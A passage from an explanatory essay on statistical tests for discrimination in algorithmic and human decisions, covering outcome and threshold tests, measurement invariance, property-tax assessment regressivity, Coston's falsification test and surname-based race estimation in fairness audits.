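A difference in this test shows that the system uses the group signal directly, but doing so can make a score more accurate. COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending, ignores gender and would pass. In the Florida data that Corbett-Davies and Goel examined, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 were re-arrested, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a 7 were re-arrested about as often as men with a 5. A version that took gender into account would fail the test but predict re-arrests more accurately.

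A score can also pass these tests and still do harm. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. In one district, half of the applicants have a risk of 5 per cent and half a risk of 25 per cent, so the average is 15. A bank that looks only at the district will reject all of them, including the half it should accept. Its score is calibrated on default, and changing an applicant's race has no effect on it. But if most of the city's Black applicants live in that district, the bank has shut them out. Redlining, the now illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, worked this way. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that a study of redlining which controls for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the neighbourhood is the means of discriminating.

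The health-cost algorithm would also pass, because it did not use race. The distortion was in the label, which this test does not check.

Some auditors therefore change features linked to a group, such as postcode, but they have to pick the right ones. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a diagnostic of this kind on synthetic patients. It identified the right mechanism in all 144 controlled cases but in none of 48 where they gave it the wrong columns, and its output did not show that it had failed.

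### The outcome test and its flaw

When people make the decisions, researchers often have only records of what was decided. A benchmark test compares how often each group receives a given decision, such as how often police search Black and white drivers after stopping them. A higher search rate for one group could mean that officers applied a double standard, or that a larger share of that group's drivers gave grounds for suspicion. To adjust for those grounds, researchers would need to know everything the officers saw.

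Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about different groups succeed. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. Researchers have applied the test to lending, hiring and publishing as well as policing.

The outcome test is flawed because it compares average success rates across everyone searched, whereas a double standard is a difference in the threshold, the lowest level of suspicion at which an officer will search. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, whatever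 their race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75 per cent of the time and searches of Black drivers 50 per cent, so the test indicates discrimination where there is none.

It can also miss discrimination. Suppose officers search Black drivers if they have at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband, but search white drivers only if the chance is at least 30 per cent.

| Chance of carrying contraband | White drivers | Black drivers |
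|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100, none searched | 100, all searched |
| 60% | 200, all searched | None |
| 80% | None | 200, all searched |
| Share of searches that succeed | 60% | 60% |

Searches of Black and white drivers succeed at the same rate, yet when the chance of success is 20 per cent, officers search every Black driver and no white drivers.

Error rates mislead in the same way. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in Florida who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had labelled a larger share of the Black defendants as high-risk. Error rates can differ between groups even when a score is exactly right about everyone, so this gap alone does not prove bias, though many readers took it as proof. Suppose courts use such a score and flag anyone with a risk above 50 per cent. In one group of 100 people, 50 have a risk of 60 per cent and 50 have a risk of 20 per cent.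 Of the 60 who will not be re-arrested, the courts flag 20, or 33 per cent. In another group of 100, only 20 people have the higher risk, and the courts flag 8 of the 72 who will not be re-arrested, or 11 per cent. The first group's rate is three times the second's, although the score is perfect and the threshold is the same. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, raises the same problem for hiring, where an auditor sees outcomes only for the people an employer took on.

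### Repairs to the outcome test

Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test, which estimates each group's threshold and the distribution of risk within the group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test could mislead in real data. Their method must assume a particular shape for the distribution of risk, and Gaebler and Goel (2024) object in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that its results are sensitive to that assumption.

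Gaebler and Goel propose running the benchmark and outcome tests together. They prove that at least one of the two must be right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk increases. So when this condition holds and both tests indicate discrimination against the same group, the conclusion is correct. The condition tends to hold when risk is about equally hard to judge in both groups.

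Without that condition, both tests can give the same wrong answer. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71 per cent of red drivers and succeed 39 per cent of the time, and search 64 per cent of blue drivers and succeed 44 per cent of the time. Both tests suggest a lower threshold for red drivers. The figures fit thresholds of 30 per cent for red drivers and 35 per cent for blue, but they fit equally well with 30 per cent for red and 25 per cent for blue, which would mean officers are harder on blue drivers. The second pair of thresholds can produce these figures if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group.

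Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with data on loan applicants, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that it held approximately in all four. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. A weakness of the check is that it estimates risk from incomplete records. For example, nobody knows whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid.

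With software, an auditor can often avoid the problem, because the threshold is known and the auditor can compare people who score close to it. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing Black and white patients at the 97th percentile of the health-cost score. The result still depends on which outcome the auditor measures. Near the threshold, the two groups had about equal costs but differed by an average of one chronic condition, so an outcome test on costs would have detected no bias.

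Even a correct finding of a double standard does not establish hostility. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Becker's original definition also covered an employer who treats workers worse because he is "ignorant of their true efficiency".

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that people with the same true value get the same readings, apart from random error, whatever group they belong to. If $X^*$ is the target, $X$ the reading and $G$ the group, then

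$$P(X \mid X^*, G) = P(X \mid X^*)$$

Calibration on the target works in the other direction, from reading to true value. The EXAKT study tested invariance, and all five oximeters failed.

Using both checks helps find the cause of a gap. When a measure is invariant but people with equal scores differ in the target by group, as with the hospital questionnaire, the likely cause is random error combined with different group averages. When invariance fails, the measure has differential error.

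When nobody can observe the target, psychologists test a question by comparing how different groups answer it, among people who answered the other questions similarly. Studies of a common depression questionnaire found that women were more likely to report crying than men who seemed equally depressed from their other answers. The crying question therefore exaggerates the difference between men and women. This method cannot detect an error that all the questions share. If every question overstated women's depression equally, a woman and a man with matching answers would not be equally depressed, but no single question would stand out.

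The test can also report a failure that is not there, if the "true" value used for matching contains noise. Property tax shows how.

### How noise can make fair property taxes look unfair

American counties tax homes in proportion to their market value, which an assessor must estimate because most homes have not sold recently. Assessments are regressive if cheap homes are assessed at a higher share of their value than expensive ones, so that their owners pay more tax per dollar of value. To test for this, researchers take homes that did sell, divide the assessed value by the sale price, and check whether the ratio falls as the price rises. This is a test of invariance in which the sale price stands in for the true value. But the sale price is also a proxy with random error, because a seller in a hurry accepts less and a buyer who especially wants a house pays more.

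Suppose an assessor values every house in a street at \$300,000. Half of them sell for \$270,000 and half for \$330,000. The ratios are 1.11 for the cheaper sales and 0.91 for the dearer ones, which looks regressive. There are two possible explanations:

- Every house is worth \$300,000 and the prices differ by luck. The assessments are perfect.
- The houses really are worth \$270,000 and \$330,000, and the assessor lacks the information to tell them apart. The owners of the cheaper houses are paying 11 per cent too much.

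The records are identical in both cases, but a second sale of each house soon afterwards would show which case is true. If the price difference was due to luck, both sets of houses would resell for about \$300,000 on average, and if it was real, it would persist.

Second sales are rare, so the assessors' professional body recommends ranking homes by the average of sale price and assessed value, as *Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Ranking by sale price alone biases the test towards finding regressivity, and ranking by assessed value alone biases it the other way. Using the average in effect attributes half of the mismatch between the two values to error by the assessor and half to error in the price.

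A weight of one half may be wrong. If the assessor's model makes the best estimate its data allow, the averaged measure understates real regressivity when the model's errors are larger than the noise in prices, and overstates it when they are smaller. An assessor could also improve the result by adding random noise to the assessments, because a home assessed too high by chance would move up the ranking as well.

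### Evidence that some of the regressivity is real

Acevedo Villena and colleagues worked with the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. They rebuilt the office's machine-learning model and tested it on 38,290 sales that were not used to train it. Even with the averaged measure, the ratio of estimate to price fell by about 9 per cent for each doubling of a home's value. Assessors prefer a change of no more than 5 per cent in either direction. Most of this unevenness came from the cheapest tenth of homes, where the typical ratio was 1.15, compared with between 0.91 and 0.96 for the other nine tenths. If the county taxed homes on these estimates, owners of the cheapest homes would pay 20 to 26 per cent more per dollar of value than other owners.

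Noise in prices probably cannot explain all of this. The model typically missed the price by about 29 per cent. The averaged measure would exaggerate the problem only if sale prices scattered by more than about 20 per cent around true values, which seems a lot for sales that the county had verified.

In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million sales nationwide between 2018 and 2023 and reported that assessments were regressive in 98 per cent of counties. Their measure uses the sale price alone and would make even perfect assessments look slightly regressive, so the figure is weaker evidence of regressivity than it seems.

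Their experiments are more convincing. For each county they built one model with three facts about each home and another with up to twelve more. In 908 counties the extra facts made a statistically significant difference, and in 907 of those the estimates became more accurate and less regressive. Luck in a sale price is unrelated to a home's features, so adding features cannot remove the false regressivity that luck creates. The regressivity that disappeared must have been real, and it arose because the first model had too little information, so its estimates clustered around the average.

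This can happen without prejudice, but it hurts some groups more. Black Americans are more likely to own cheaper homes. In a further experiment, Smith and colleagues added census data on each neighbourhood's income, education and employment, but not race. The added data lowered assessments, on average, in neighbourhoods where more than about 30 per cent of residents were Black.

The size of the problem is in dispute, partly because estimates depend on whose data is used. Most counties do not publish their sales and assessments, so national studies buy records from data brokers. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compared such records with accurate ones and found that estimates of regressivity differed considerably between brokers, some too high and others too low. Smith and colleagues used one broker's records and accept that the level of regressivity depends on the source.

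Acevedo Villena and colleagues trained the model with a penalty for errors that rise or fall with price. One version roughly halved the measured regressivity, from 8.8 to 4.5 per cent per doubling of price, and increased the typical error on the logarithm of price by 3 per cent. But the penalty applies to the whole trend, and if part of that trend comes from noise in prices rather than from the model, a strong enough penalty would push assessments of cheap homes too low. The researchers acknowledge that removing the trend would not prove the assessments fair.

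### Coston's falsification test

Many targets have nothing like a sale price to compare estimates with. For these, Coston proposes a five-step test of whether a score predicts a forbidden outcome, such as race, as well as it predicts the outcomes it is meant to predict.

1. Choose the permitted and forbidden outcomes before looking at any results. For law-school admissions, Coston permits first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and forbids race and gender.
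2. Recalibrate the score separately for each outcome. On a sample set aside for this purpose, fit a curve that converts the score $s$ into a probability of that outcome, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(a + bs)})$.
3. For each person, calculate the loss on each outcome. One common choice is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the recalibrated score gave to what actually happened. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.
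4. Rank the outcomes for each person from the smallest loss to the largest, and average the forbidden outcome's rank over everyone.
5. Shuffle the losses within each person many times to see how high that average would go by chance. The score passes if the forbidden outcome ranks significantly worse than chance would explain.

Recalibration is meant to reveal information that is hard to see in the raw score. A score centred on 50 per cent looks like a bad prediction of an outcome that happens to 93 per cent of people, even if it ranks people perfectly.

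Coston trained a model to predict first-year grades from college grades and scores on the law-school admission test. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 46 per cent of people and the best predicted for 2 per cent. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted for 91 per cent. A second model, trained to conceal race, did not pass either, though it would have passed without recalibration.

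Coston calls a failed test inconclusive. The test limits the chance that a bad score passes, but not the chance that a good one fails. A good score may well fail if the test includes too few people.

Another reason for caution would remain even with more data. In this dataset, 93 per cent of people are white. After recalibration, a score unrelated to race or grades would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, so the loss on race would be 0.07 for every white person. It would give everyone about a 50 per cent chance of above-average grades, so the loss on grades would be 0.69. The loss would therefore be lower on race than on grades for 93 per cent of people, although the score contains no information about either.

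One of Coston's checks suggests that this happens in practice. The model failed again when high family income was the forbidden outcome, and it predicted income better than it predicted grades for 92 per cent of people. About 92 per cent of applicants did not have a high income. Yet the model scored a randomly chosen high-income applicant above another randomly chosen applicant only 54 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. A fairer comparison might measure how much the score reduces each loss compared with using the outcome's overall frequency alone.

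The same comparison of random pairs gives 89 per cent for race and 63 per cent for first-year grades, and it does not depend on how many people are white. This comparison, not the failed test, gives reason to think that the model's scores carry more information about race than about grades. It is not evidence of discrimination, since admission test scores could differ between groups because of earlier schooling and still be the best available guide to grades.

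Passing the test also has limits, because it does not show whether the permitted outcome is itself a good measure. Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest as the permitted outcome. The score did not pass for being under 25 and narrowly missed passing for race. Passing both would have shown that COMPAS predicts arrests better than it predicts age or race, but not whether arrests are a good record of crime.

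### Audits that have to guess people's race

Most of these tests require knowing which group each person belongs to, and often nobody has recorded it. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants for their race except for mortgages. Auditors then estimate race from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts from two figures for each racial group $k$: $u_k$, the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and $v_k$, the share of the group's members who live in the person's area. The probability that the person belongs to group $j$ is then

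$$\frac{u_j v_j}{\sum_k u_k v_k}$$

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a district is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that someone with that surname in that district is Black is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 4} = 0.2$$

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. That is often false, because relatives who share a surname tend to live near one another.

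Federal regulators used estimates of race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered allowing them. Auditors commonly label each person with their most likely race and then compare the groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that each labelled group's result is a mixture of the true groups' results, weighted by each true group's share of the labelled group.

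Suppose Black drivers pay \$1,200 a year for car insurance and white drivers pay \$1,000. An auditor labels 100 drivers as Black and 900 as white. Of these labels, 70 of the first group and 855 of the second are correct, or 92.5 per cent overall. But the average premium is \$1,140 in the group labelled Black and \$1,010 in the group labelled white, so the audit finds a gap of \$130 instead of \$200.

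That calculation assumes that the mislabelled people pay what is typical for their true group. If they don't, the measured gap can be larger than the true one. Suppose premiums depend only on the area, at \$1,200 in mostly Black areas and \$1,000 in mostly white ones. If 70 per cent of Black drivers and 10 per cent of white drivers live in the mostly Black areas, they pay \$1,140 and \$1,020 on average, a gap of \$120. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority in their area measures a gap of \$200. Xin, Hooker and Huang found both effects when they linked North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, to car insurance premiums in their postcodes. An auditor who sees only the labels cannot tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one.

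Using the probabilities directly avoids the mixing under certain conditions. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, shows that a regression on calibrated probabilities recovers the true differences between groups, because people's actual race then varies around the estimate, as in the Berkson errors that leave a slope unbiased. In Kurbucz's main simulation, replacing the probabilities with labels gave 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value 1 per cent of the time. The method requires surname and address to give no further information about the outcome once race and the other variables in the analysis are known. The insurer's prices in the example depend on address, so this condition fails unless the analysis also accounts for area.

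If race is missing for only some people, an auditor should check how much the audit's conclusion varies even when the labels are complete. In Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommended model in 37 per cent of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new sample changed it in 54 per cent.

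### An order for the tests

An error at one stage of an audit carries over to the next, so the order matters.

1. Establish how the auditor knows each person's group. If someone guessed it, compare the guesses with a sample of people who have stated their own race.
2. Check the proxy against the target, in both directions if possible. If nobody can measure the target, run a sensitivity analysis, and use Coston's test to look for a score that tracks something else. This comes before any comparison of outcomes, because an outcome test on a bad label can clear a harmful system.
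3. Change only the group signal. This is cheap and could come earlier, but whether using the group makes the score better or worse depends on whether the label is sound.
4. Look for a double standard in the decisions. Compare people close to the threshold if it is known, and otherwise run the benchmark and outcome tests together.
5. Look for the cause in documents and testimony.

None of the statistical tests can detect intent. Officials in Cook County once took bribes to lower the assessments of expensive properties, which makes a tax regressive in the same way as a model with too little data, and it took an FBI investigation to expose them. Smith and colleagues also report that in Edwards, Mississippi, in 1966, after Black residents organised boycotts and pickets, the local assessor raised the assessments of Black-owned homes by ten times as much as those of white-owned homes. A comparison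 of assessments with sale prices could have shown that Black owners were overtaxed. But the largest increases went to people who had taken part in the boycott, and an investigator would have needed to know their names to discover that.
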